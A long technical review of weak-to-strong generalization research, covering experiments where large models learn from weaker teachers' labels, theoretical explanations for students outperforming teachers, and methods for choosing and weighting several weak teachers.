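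The researchers added the teacher's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could match the labels by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. This is a worst case, because a future model would have to predict the human's answer instead of being given it, but it shows that the main result depends on the teacher's answers being difficult to copy.

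Later evidence on newer models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that students gained more on tasks where they resembled their teachers less. But similarity depended mostly on the task, so some other feature of those tasks could explain the larger gains.

The second concern is pretraining leakage. Pretraining text contains a lot of human-level work, and probably questions much like those in the tests, so the student may have seen good answers before the teacher labelled anything. On many of the seven language tasks tested, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after full fine-tuning, which suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed. Human text would contain no examples of a superhuman ability, so that ability might be harder to bring out.

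To test for leakage, Burns and colleagues built the students on image models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

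A weak teacher can therefore bring out knowledge that the student never saw labelled. However, the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each image model, which may have made AlexNet's mistakes harder to learn. Sorting photographs into familiar categories is also far from a superhuman task.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pretraining a student needs. The students were copies of two open models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models with about 1 billion parameters taught each copy to predict which responses were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies did worse than their teachers. Later copies overtook the teachers, after which accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

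This shows that pretraining is essential for these models, but not which part of it matters. General language skill and exposure to human judgements both grow as a model reads more text, so the experiment can't rule leakage in or out. Yao and colleagues also found that a linear probe's accuracy on the untouched model strongly predicted the weakly trained student's accuracy, with an R² of about 0.90 in one case. This correlation is less informative than it sounds because the student was also a linear layer on a frozen model, so the two measurements differ mainly in whose labels they used.

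### Replications on open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its teacher on 21 of the 25 datasets, and the other four were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly. The basic result therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models, or on the teacher and student coming from the same family.

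The benefit of the confidence loss did not replicate as clearly. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). EleutherAI points out that this doesn't contradict the original work, in which the loss also had little effect at roughly these model sizes. Two other loss functions brought no consistent improvement, and neither did having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels. Methods based on probes mostly made results worse.

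EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The failure of several methods is weak evidence for this, especially since Burns and colleagues got their largest improvements with much larger students.

Other groups have had mixed results with the confidence loss. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with α = 0.2. *Generalizing Trust* (2025), which studied properties such as privacy, found that students tended to get worse as the maximum α rose from 0 to 1, and settled on values between 0.1 and 0.3. It could not use the loss for its one free-text task. Anyone using the method would need to choose α carefully, which is hard to do without clean labels.

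Preferences have remained difficult. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days working by hand on four earlier methods to reach a PGR of 0.23. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on six public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama students with 8 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 1 billion, and Qwen3 students of the same size from a teacher with 1.7 billion. The table shows how many percentage points each student gained over its teacher on test questions from the same dataset.

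| Dataset | Llama, ordinary | Llama, confidence loss | Qwen3, ordinary | Qwen3, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | −2.12 | −3.06 | −2.30 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 2.23 | 0.45 | 1.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 0.99 | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 3.26 | 1.48 | 0.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 5.08 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| RAIL | 1.03 | −1.34 | −0.51 | −0.82 |

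With ordinary training, every Llama student beat its teacher, but three of the six Qwen3 students did worse than theirs. The confidence loss helped in six of the twelve cases and hurt in the other six. The teachers scored close to the ceiling set by training on clean labels, which left their students little room to improve. The small gaps also make PGR uninformative. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen3 teacher was only about 0.08 points below the ceiling, so a gain of 1.23 points gives a PGR of about 15.

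Le and colleagues also tested each student on the other datasets about the same quality, which had different questions and different people judging the answers. With ordinary training, the student beat its teacher in 22 of these 24 tests, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the last. The researchers nevertheless present their results as a warning that success on one dataset may not carry over to another. On the new datasets, the students fell short of the ceiling by an average of 6.37 points, but the researchers attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall would remain if the students had trained on clean labels from the original dataset.

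Their own method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the student's internal activations move too far from those of the original pretrained model. With this penalty, students beat their teachers on the original dataset in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. A typical training run took about 14% longer. In one setting, penalising changes to the parameters also helped, although Burns and colleagues had found no significant benefit from similar restrictions. Students trained with ANCHOR did not always beat their teachers on new data. A Qwen3 student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this.

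## Why a student can outperform the teacher it copies

Burns and colleagues trained large models to match a small model's answers, and the large models became more accurate than the small one. The small model's mistakes followed patterns, so random label noise doesn't explain why the large models did better. Given enough labels, a student that can represent everything its teacher does should learn those patterns too. Several theories explain why it may not, mostly for models simple enough to analyse exactly.

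### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability and raises it when the hypothesis predicts the data well. Suppose a teacher labels emails with a fixed rule that is wrong on 10% of them, and the student considers two hypotheses about the labels. One is that the labels are the true answers with 10% random errors, and the other is that they come from the teacher's rule, which predicts each label with 99% confidence.

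The label is 1.1 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first when the rule is right (0.99/0.90), and 9.9 times as likely when the rule is wrong (0.99/0.10). Even if the student starts out believing the first hypothesis is a million times more probable, the second overtakes it after about 44 labels, or about 88 if the starting odds are a trillion to one. From then on, a student that outputs its best prediction of the label repeats the teacher's mistakes.

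The delay is much longer when the teacher's rule is hard to specify. If it takes 100,000 bits to pick the rule out from the alternatives, the same calculation gives about 220,000 labels. A small language model's mistakes depend on millions of parameters, so a student may need a great many labels to learn all of those mistakes.

The student may also lack the hypothesis it needs to imitate the teacher, even if it knows every rule the teacher knows. Suppose the teacher can't decide between "everything from this sender is spam" and "nothing from this sender is spam", and picks one at random for each email. Neither rule predicts the resulting mixture of labels. To imitate this teacher, the student needs a further hypothesis, that the teacher chooses between the two rules at random.

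These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A powerful enough student with enough labels should eventually imitate its teacher, so any explanation of the student's gain has to include what prevents that imitation.

### Mistakes the student cannot represent

The simplest reason a student can outperform its teacher is that it cannot express some of the teacher's mistakes. In a simplified example, each model is a point on a plane, and its error is its squared distance from the correct answer. The student can only move along the horizontal axis, which contains the correct answer. If the teacher is off by 1 horizontally and 2 vertically, its error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student gets as close to the teacher as it can by matching its horizontal position, which leaves the student with an error of 1. If the teacher is instead off by 2 horizontally and 1 vertically, its error is still 5, but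 the student's error is 4.

In both cases the gain equals the misfit, which is the squared distance that remains between student and teacher after training. It is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this:

teacher's error − student's error ≥ misfit.

The result assumes squared error, enough labels for the student to get as close to the teacher as it can, and a student that can represent the correct answer. The set of functions available to the student must also be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. In the proof, the student is the closest point to the teacher in this set, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to any other point in the set meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The correct answer is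 one of those other points, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Li and Cai use the same algebra to split the combined error of several teachers into inherited and filtered parts.

Misfit is an attractive measure because it can be calculated without clean labels. But when the conditions fail, a student with a large misfit can do worse than its teacher. Suppose the correct answer is (3, 4), which is off the student's axis, and the teacher is exactly right. The student ends up at (3, 0), so its misfit and error are both 16, while the teacher's error is zero. Or suppose the student can only answer 0 or 10, which is not a convex set. If the correct answer is 10 and the teacher's answer is 4, the student picks 0, and its error is 100 compared with the teacher's 36.

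The convexity condition holds when the student trains only a linear layer on top of fixed features, but generally not when it trains a whole neural network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result from squared error to a wider family of losses, the Bregman divergences. Without clean labels, an experimenter cannot tell whether a student departs from its teacher's labels because it rejected mistakes or because it missed part of the truth.

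### Correct labels on neighbouring examples

A student may be able to copy a teacher's mistake only by disagreeing with the teacher on other examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies students that tend to give similar examples the same answer. Suppose a teacher labels 40 very similar spam emails, marking 30 correctly as spam and 10 wrongly as genuine. A student that gives all 40 the same answer disagrees with 10 labels if it answers "spam" and with 30 if it answers "genuine". It therefore matches the labels best by answering "spam", which corrects the teacher's 10 mistakes.

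With only four correctly labelled neighbours, the same student would match more of the teacher's labels by answering "genuine" for all 14 emails. It would then copy the teacher's 10 mistakes and add four of its own. The theory therefore requires a condition called expansion, which means that groups of wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A teacher that mislabels every spam email mentioning an invoice may violate this condition, because the closest neighbours of those emails are other invoice emails with the same wrong label.

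A student can also learn to label examples that the teacher left unlabelled, if they are similar to labelled ones. For example, it can label an email "spam" because similar emails were labelled spam, even if none of the labelling rules gave it a label. The theorem for data programming could not explain this benefit, but the neighbourhood theory can, because it takes the similarity between emails into account.

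In the theory, which examples count as neighbours depends on the student, including how it was pretrained. A pretrained model may treat "confirm your login details" and "send us your password" as similar although they share almost no words, while a less capable model may not. The expansion condition is difficult to check because the experimenter needs to know which of the teacher's labels are wrong.

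### Regularisation and early stopping

The student can also benefit from training more cautiously than its teacher did. Suppose the input has two independent features, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the correct answer is the value of the first, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. A teacher trained on a few noisy examples learns weights of 1 and 5. The second weight is far off because the second feature hardly varies, so the examples provide little evidence about its weight and noise in the labels can shift it a lot. The teacher's squared error is 0.01 × 5² = 0.25.

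Regularisation discourages large weights. One common form, ridge regression, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited labels from the teacher and a penalty of 0.1, the student multiplies each of the teacher's weights by

variance / (variance + 0.1).

The student keeps 91% of the first weight and 9% of the second, and its error falls to about 0.01. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) showed that a student can compensate in this way for a teacher with too little regularisation.

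This only works if the correct answer depends mainly on the high-variance features. If the correct weights had been 1 and 5, the same teacher would have been perfect, and the same student would have had an error of about 0.21. The teacher's labels are identical in the two cases, so they provide no way to tell whether the student is removing noise or correct information.

Early stopping has a similar effect because the student learns high-variance features first. Under gradient flow, an idealised version of training with very small steps, the share of each teacher weight that the student has copied by time t is

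1 − e^(−variance × t).

The table applies this to the same teacher, whose error is 0.25.

| Training time | Share of first weight copied | Share of second weight copied | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.039 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.247 |

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used this effect to show that a student can outperform its teacher without any pretraining. They studied two-layer random feature networks, in which the first layer computes fixed random combinations of the inputs and training adjusts only the second. The teacher had few random features but unlimited clean data, so its only errors came from its small size. The student had many more features and was trained only on the teacher's labels.

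Each of the teacher's features mixes many directions of the input. When the teacher combines a few of them to approximate the target, it also introduces error in directions unrelated to the target. Most of this error lies in low-variance directions, which a large student learns late. If training stops early enough, the student has copied the target and little of the error.

In simulations with 32 input dimensions, the student had 16,384 features and the teachers had between 16 and 256. The student's lowest error was about 1.18 × (teacher's error)^1.85, so a teacher with an error of 0.2 would produce a student with an error of about 0.06. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the stopping time that gave the lowest true error. Training past that point reduced the gain, and a student trained to the end had the same error as its teacher.

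### A student with no such advantage

In each of these explanations, the student has something its teacher lacks, such as better features, stronger regularisation or a well-chosen stopping time. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a student can improve on its teacher without any of these. Their teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule until they fit their labels exactly, with no explicit regularisation. They found that the student can still outperform the teacher if it is trained on the right number of teacher-labelled examples.

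With p input dimensions and at least p examples, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly, so it performs no better than the teacher. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and the training rule selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. The student keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that its examples determine. On average, it keeps more in high-variance directions than in low-variance ones. If the teacher's noise is mostly in the low-variance directions, the student can lose more noise than signal.

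If every direction has the same variance, the student shrinks signal and noise equally and does not improve on the teacher. The researchers therefore assumed that the variance of the i-th direction is i^(−α), so the variance falls faster when α is larger. They simulated 400 dimensions, with a teacher trained on 200 noisy labels, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The table shows how the outcome depended on the number of teacher-labelled examples.

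| α | Variance of the label noise | Student does worse than the teacher | Student does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | Up to 17 examples | From 18 |
| 1.8 | 2 | Never | Throughout |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | Up to 38 examples | From 39 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 3 to 29 examples | 1 or 2 examples, and from 30 |

In every case, the gain disappears as the number of examples approaches 400. The theory predicted the crossing points fairly well. In one case, it predicted a crossing at 34 examples, and the simulation gave 38. The theory covers values of α between 1 and about 2.41, and the researchers only conjecture that other gradual declines in variance behave similarly.

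The result answers the question as posed, but the teacher in this setting is easy to improve on because it had half as many examples as dimensions and fitted every noisy label exactly. The student's shortage of teacher-labelled examples acts as a regulariser that the teacher lacked, so the reason for the gain is similar to the one in Moniri and Hassani's work.

Zeinalpour and Najafi then gave the student more random features than its teacher. The number of features or the number of examples, whichever is smaller, now determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. They call the smaller number the active bottleneck. In one setting, 20 of the 400 input dimensions carry the signal, and the teacher has 16 features while the student has 320. As the teacher labels more examples, the formulas predict a gain between about 45 and 143 examples, a loss from there to about 649, and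 a gain again beyond that.

In this second model, the student can outperform its teacher only if it has more features than the teacher, but having more features is not enough. If the student has fewer features or fewer examples than there are dimensions carrying the signal, it cannot recover the signal and does worse than its teacher.

### How far ahead the student can get

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain. They scale squared error so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. If a teacher fits the target as well as its features allow and has error L, the average square of its answers is 1 − L. When L is 0.99, the answers have a typical size of 0.1. A student that starts at zero and trains towards these answers never gives larger ones on average. The target has a typical size of 1, so the student remains at least 0.9 away from it, and its squared error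 is at least 0.81.

A more careful argument raises this to 0.90. In general,

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L².

| Teacher's error | Lowest possible error for the student |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 |

A student can therefore be far better than a good teacher, but not far better than a teacher that barely improves on always answering zero. Even in a chain of students, each teaching the next, the last student's error is at least L²/4, however long the chain is. This limit applies to any features, including pretrained ones, as long as the student learns the weights on them from zero.

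Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that a student's error can shrink as fast as the square of its teacher's error. This holds when the target is a single spherical harmonic, a wave-like pattern on a sphere, like a pure tone in sound. For standard networks, the result assumes that random features behave like Gaussian ones, which the researchers support with simulations but do not prove. When the target combines several patterns, the best time to stop training for one can be wrong for another, and the improvement may be smaller.

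The limit doesn't apply to a student that starts from pretrained weights, as the language models in the experiments by Burns and colleagues did. If such a student already outperforms the teacher when training begins, a few updates in roughly the right direction may make it much better than the teacher. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about learning a new task from a poor teacher, but has little bearing on eliciting an ability the student already has.

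### A teacher whose error never shrinks

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that seems to break this limit. In the paper's model, the teacher's error can stay the same no matter how many noisy labels it trains on, while the error of a student trained only on the teacher's answers falls towards zero. The student's error can even fall at the minimax rate, the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for this class of problems.

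A student can outperform its teacher when the teacher has learned the signal along with a lot of noise, and the student copies less of the noise. Suppose a teacher trained on n noisy labels uses so little regularisation that it fits about n directions of the data. Each direction adds roughly 1/n of the label noise to its error, so the total doesn't shrink as n grows. A better-regularised student might keep only the √n directions with the highest variance. It then copies about √n/n of the label noise, which is 1% when n is 10,000 and 0.1% when n is a million. The student also misses any signal in the directions it drops, so the best number to keep depends on how the signal is spread across directions.

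Medvedev and colleagues' limit probably doesn't cover this teacher, because it assumes that scaling down the teacher's answers cannot reduce the teacher's error. With a noisy teacher, it can. If the target has an average square of 1 and the teacher adds independent noise with an average square of 0.5, multiplying its answers by two-thirds cuts its error from 0.5 to 0.33. The teacher's answers therefore reveal much more about the target than you would expect from its error.

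Wu and colleagues also prove that the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than that of an optimally tuned teacher. If the teacher had too little regularisation, retraining it on its original labels with proper regularisation could achieve the same rate, so the student is more useful when those labels are no longer available. When the teacher's error doesn't shrink at all, the student can reach the best rate only if the number of teacher-labelled examples grows at least as fast as the number of noisy labels the teacher trained on.

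In their model, when noise dominates the teacher's error and the student has unlimited teacher-labelled examples, the student must have fewer features than the teacher to improve on the teacher's rate, so its advantage comes from being simpler. When the teacher's error comes mainly from its limited features, a larger student can improve on the rate, even if the teacher trained on clean labels. This happens only for sufficiently smooth targets and in a narrower range of settings. The formulas for the student's error closely matched simulations and experiments on MNIST.

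### From guessing to success

Squared error can also understate how well a student classifies. Suppose the correct answers are +1 and −1, and the student always answers +0.1 or −0.1 with the right sign. Its squared error is 0.81, but it classifies every example correctly. So a teacher barely better than chance might still produce an excellent classifier.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can outperform the teacher it copies. The teacher trains on a limited number of clean labels, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. It then labels a much larger set of examples for the student. The student has all of the teacher's features and many more, so it could copy the teacher exactly. But its features also make the direction that determines the true label more prominent than the teacher's features do.

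As the problem grows, the student's accuracy also approaches 50% if it receives too few teacher-labelled examples, but approaches 100% if it receives enough, with a sharp transition between the two. The student fits every training label exactly, including the nearly half that are wrong. This does little harm because the adjustments that fit the wrong labels are spread over a huge number of unimportant directions, where they barely affect new predictions. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

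In some of these settings, the strong model would do no better than guessing if it trained directly on the teacher's original clean labels. Many very poor labels can then be more useful than a few perfect ones. But the proof assumes Gaussian features conveniently arranged so that a single prominent direction determines the true answer. A real teacher could be much harder to outperform if its mistakes lie along the student's prominent directions.

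Additional labels help Wu and Sahai's student, but they eventually eliminate the gain in Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model. The results are compatible because Wu and Sahai's student always has more features than examples, so it never has enough labels to determine the teacher's rule completely.

### Evidence from language models

The prediction about early stopping has the most direct support. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students of much weaker teachers often became more accurate at first and then less accurate as they learned the teachers' mistakes. Medvedev and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. The cause may differ, though, because Burns and colleagues didn't measure whether the teachers' mistakes lay in directions that the student learns late.

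Both the misfit theory and the Bayesian objection predict little gain when the teacher's mistakes are easy for the student to copy. Burns and colleagues found little gain when they put the teacher's answer in the prompt, and when linear classifiers learned from other linear classifiers whose answers they could reproduce exactly.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This is harder to explain with a simple version of either idea, because a larger model can represent more and so should be better at imitation. A plausible explanation from the neighbourhood theory is that a larger model groups examples by meaning, so it has to separate similar cases to copy an arbitrary mistake. But larger models would also copy fewer mistakes if they were simply more accurate before they saw any labels.

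Being larger than its teacher does not seem to be enough for a language model to outperform it, although it is enough for a random feature network. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, students taken from the earliest stages of pretraining did worse than their much smaller teachers.

The evidence on the number of labels is less direct. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on other models' outputs. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, the study found that beyond some point, more teacher-labelled examples made the student overfit to the teacher, and the student's advantage over it shrank towards zero. This matches the upper end of the range in the active-bottleneck theory. It also matches the Bayesian objection, which predicts that the student will imitate the teacher in the long run, without relying on any of that theory's details.

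The more precise predictions rest on simulations of much simpler models. These include the thresholds for the number of examples and the rule that a student's error falls at best as the square of its teacher's. A fair test of that rule on language models would require training a new output layer from zero, because the theorem doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning. It would also require measuring squared error, since accuracy can be perfect even when squared error is high.

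## Choosing and weighting several weak teachers for one student

A student inherits some of its teacher's mistakes and filters out others, so two equally accurate teachers can produce students of very different quality. Label models such as Dawid and Skene's give more weight to the teachers they estimate to be most accurate. Theories of why students outperform their teachers suggest giving more weight to teachers whose mistakes the student won't absorb, and these may not be the most accurate ones.

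### Five small models teaching a large one

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* compares three ways of combining teachers on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The student was Qwen-7B, and the five teachers were models of 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters from different developers.

The simplest method computes the student's loss against each teacher's label and averages the results. The second uses FlyingSquid, the label model that solves for accuracies in groups of three, to merge the votes before training. In the third, the Bayesian method, the student outputs an amount of evidence for each answer instead of a probability. Evidence of 8 for "correct" and 2 for "incorrect" means a probability of 80%. So does evidence of 80 and 20, but with more certainty. For each label, the loss is

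log(total evidence) − log(evidence for that label) + a penalty on evidence for other answers.

Without the penalty, this is the usual cross-entropy loss on the 80% probability, so the penalty is the main difference from plain averaging.

The teachers were 68.5% to 73.1% accurate, and the ceiling was 89.8%. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent, with and without the confidence loss introduced by Burns and colleagues.

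| Source of the labels | Ordinary training | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with a single teacher | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Five teachers, averaging | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Five teachers, FlyingSquid | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Five teachers, Bayesian | 83.1 | 86.6 |

Five teachers were no better than the best one with ordinary training, but the Bayesian method gained 2.3 points with the confidence loss. With only three teachers and the confidence loss, averaging and FlyingSquid scored 83.1% and 82.5%, below the 84.1% achieved by the best of those three alone. Matching the best teacher is still useful, because identifying it requires clean labels.

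The paper doesn't give the accuracy of the teachers' combined answer, but we can estimate it from how often they agreed. Two teachers gave the same answer about 75% of the time, whereas independent teachers with an average accuracy of 71% would agree only 59% of the time. The paper takes the 75% as a sign that the teachers complement each other, but it means that both are wrong on about 16% of questions, twice as often as if their mistakes were independent. Under a standard model of correlated votes, the beta-binomial, their majority vote would be about 74% accurate, so the student probably beat the combined teachers by more than 10 points. Most of that gain doesn't require several teachers, since the most accurate one alone raised the student's accuracy from 73.1% to 83.8%.

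### When a teacher's accuracy was a poor guide

In the single-teacher experiments on SciQ with ordinary training, the more accurate the teacher was, the more accurate its student was.

On CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension and common sense, GPT2-Large and OPT-1.3B were both 64.2% accurate as teachers, but their students' accuracy differed. With the confidence loss, GPT2-Large's student scored 65.1% and OPT-1.3B's scored 70.4%, a difference much larger than the variation between repeat runs.

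The third task was to extract details, such as the time of a meeting, from requests to a voice assistant. The student was Llama-2-7B. Of the five teachers, BLOOM was the worst, with an F1 of 65.1, and TinyLlama was the second best, with 67.6. But with ordinary training, the student scored 69.0 when taught by BLOOM and 66.7 when taught by TinyLlama, which was below TinyLlama's score.

The researchers tried three ways of weighting the teachers on this task. Equal weights gave an F1 of 71.5 and fixed, unequal weights gave 72.1, a difference within the variation between runs. Weighting each teacher by its confidence in each answer gave only 68.7. Among the fixed weights, BLOOM tied for the largest, 0.3, and TinyLlama tied for the smallest, 0.1. The researchers say these weights reflect the models' performance, but they follow the performance gap recovered (PGR) by each teacher's student with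 the confidence loss, not the teachers' own scores. If the PGR figures came from the test data, the comparison is biased towards the fixed weights.

TinyLlama was also the most harmful teacher when the teachers chose a single answer together. In this method, each teacher proposes several answers, all the teachers score every proposal, and the student trains on the one with the highest total. With four teachers, the student's F1 was 71.1. Adding TinyLlama lowered it to 67.1, but only to 70.6 if TinyLlama proposed answers without scoring them. A model that is bad at choosing between answers can evidently still be good at producing them.

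### Training teachers to correct each other

Instead of taking whatever teachers are available, an experimenter can train them to make different mistakes. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted AdaBoost, a classic method that trains each new classifier mainly on examples its predecessors got wrong. Their version works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model produces one at a time:

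1. Train a small model on questions with clean answers, giving every answer token equal weight.
2. Find the tokens that it predicts wrongly, and increase their weight.
3. Train another copy of the small model on tokens sampled according to the new weights.
4. Repeat, for up to five teachers.
5. To answer a new question, average the teachers' probabilities for each token, giving more weight to teachers with fewer errors.

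If a teacher's weighted error rate is ε and the original pretrained model's error rate is ε₀, the teacher's vote has weight

ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ln((1 − ε₀)/ε₀).

If the pretrained model gets 40% of tokens wrong, a teacher with a 20% error rate gets a weight of 0.98, one with 30% gets 0.44, and one with 40% gets zero because training did not reduce its error rate. AdaBoost normally compares each classifier with random guessing, but almost any model does better than that with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, so this baseline would give all the teachers nearly the same weight.

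The table shows accuracy in per cent with Qwen2.5-3B teachers and a Qwen2.5-7B student. For the "harder" rows, the teachers had clean answers only to easier questions.

| Test | One teacher | Combined teachers | Student of one teacher | Student of combined teachers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz (qualitative reasoning) | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
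| Maths | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| ARC, harder | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Quartz, harder | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Maths, harder | 33.0 | 37.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.9 |

The student beat its combined teachers on all six tests and on three more sets of maths questions from another benchmark. Across the nine tests, combining teachers raised the student's accuracy by an average of 2.1 points compared with using one teacher.

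The student also trained on the teachers' clean answers, so its results aren't due to the weak labels alone. On the harder maths questions, a copy of the student trained only on those clean answers scored 49.0%, 12 points above the combined teachers. Adding the weak labels still raised scores on every test, by 1.3 to 10.7 points, which suggests that weak labels can be worth adding even when some clean ones are available.

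Larger improvements in the teachers did not reliably produce larger improvements in the student. On the harder Quartz questions, combining teachers raised their accuracy by 1.0 points and the student's by 2.4. On college maths, the teachers gained 4.0 points and the student gained 1.0. Across the nine tests, the correlation between the two improvements is only about 0.14, but the differences are so small that chance may explain much of the scatter.

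### Teachers who each know part of a task

Averaging works badly when only one teacher is right and the others are confidently wrong. Liu and Alahi (2024) studied this case in *Co-Supervised Learning*, using photographs from ImageNet. They divided its 1,000 classes among two, four or eight specialist teachers built on AlexNet. With eight teachers, each covered 125 classes and could not correctly label images from any other class. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a much stronger image model.

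The program uses the student's predictions to choose which teacher labels each photograph. A generalist AlexNet teaches the student first. The program then gives each photograph the label from the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current answer, discards labels that look doubtful, and trains the student on the rest. It repeats this with more specialised teachers. The procedure resembles expectation-maximisation, with the student's guesses in place of the unknown answers.

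This works if the student can already roughly classify a photograph. A student that recognises a dog can pick the dog specialist and learn the breed from it. But if it misclassifies a wolf as a dog, it will also pick the dog specialist, whose label will confirm the mistake.

When Liu and Alahi used the true classes to pick the specialist, label accuracy rose by more than 5 points each time they doubled the number of specialists. Using the student's predictions instead achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. With eight specialists and the doubtful labels removed, the student's PGR was more than 15% better than with one generalist. On DomainNet, which contains sketches, paintings and other kinds of image, six specialists improved PGR by 17% when the teachers gave single answers and 14% when they gave probabilities. The comparison with one generalist doesn't establish whether the student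 was more accurate than the specialists' combined labels. Liu and Alahi tested only image classification, and a language task may be harder to divide into specialities.

The student's knowledge can also enter the labels through an assistant that helps the teacher. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) tested this on SciQ with a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model as the teacher. The assistant was Qwen-7B, the same model as the student, prompted with examples rather than trained for the role. In separate experiments, several small models fine-tuned on the task acted as teachers. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains from this work as limited. An assistant identical to the student is likely to make the same mistakes, so it can improve the labels without giving the student much new information.

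### Measuring shared mistakes

To choose teachers who make different mistakes, we need a measure of how similar two models are. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often simply by both being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* corrects for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

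Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose one model is right on 80% of four-option questions and the other on 70%. With independent mistakes, both would be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%. They would pick the same wrong option a third of the times both were wrong, so chance agreement is 58%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. Zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

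The full CAPA measure uses models' probabilities for each option, so two models that give an option 51% and 49% don't count as opposites. Calculating it requires some clean labels, because chance agreement depends on accuracy. Without the probabilities, the five SciQ teachers had a CAPA of about 0.39 with each other. By a standard formula for correlated measurements, averaging five such votes reduces random error only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

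The researchers tested whether the similarity between a teacher and a student, measured by CAPA before training, predicts how much the student improves. They used four teachers and three students on 15 language tasks, and measured gain as the increase over the student's starting accuracy. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so students improved more where they differed more from their teachers. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since a student that starts far behind its teacher has more to learn. After they controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, which explains only about 12% of the remaining variation.

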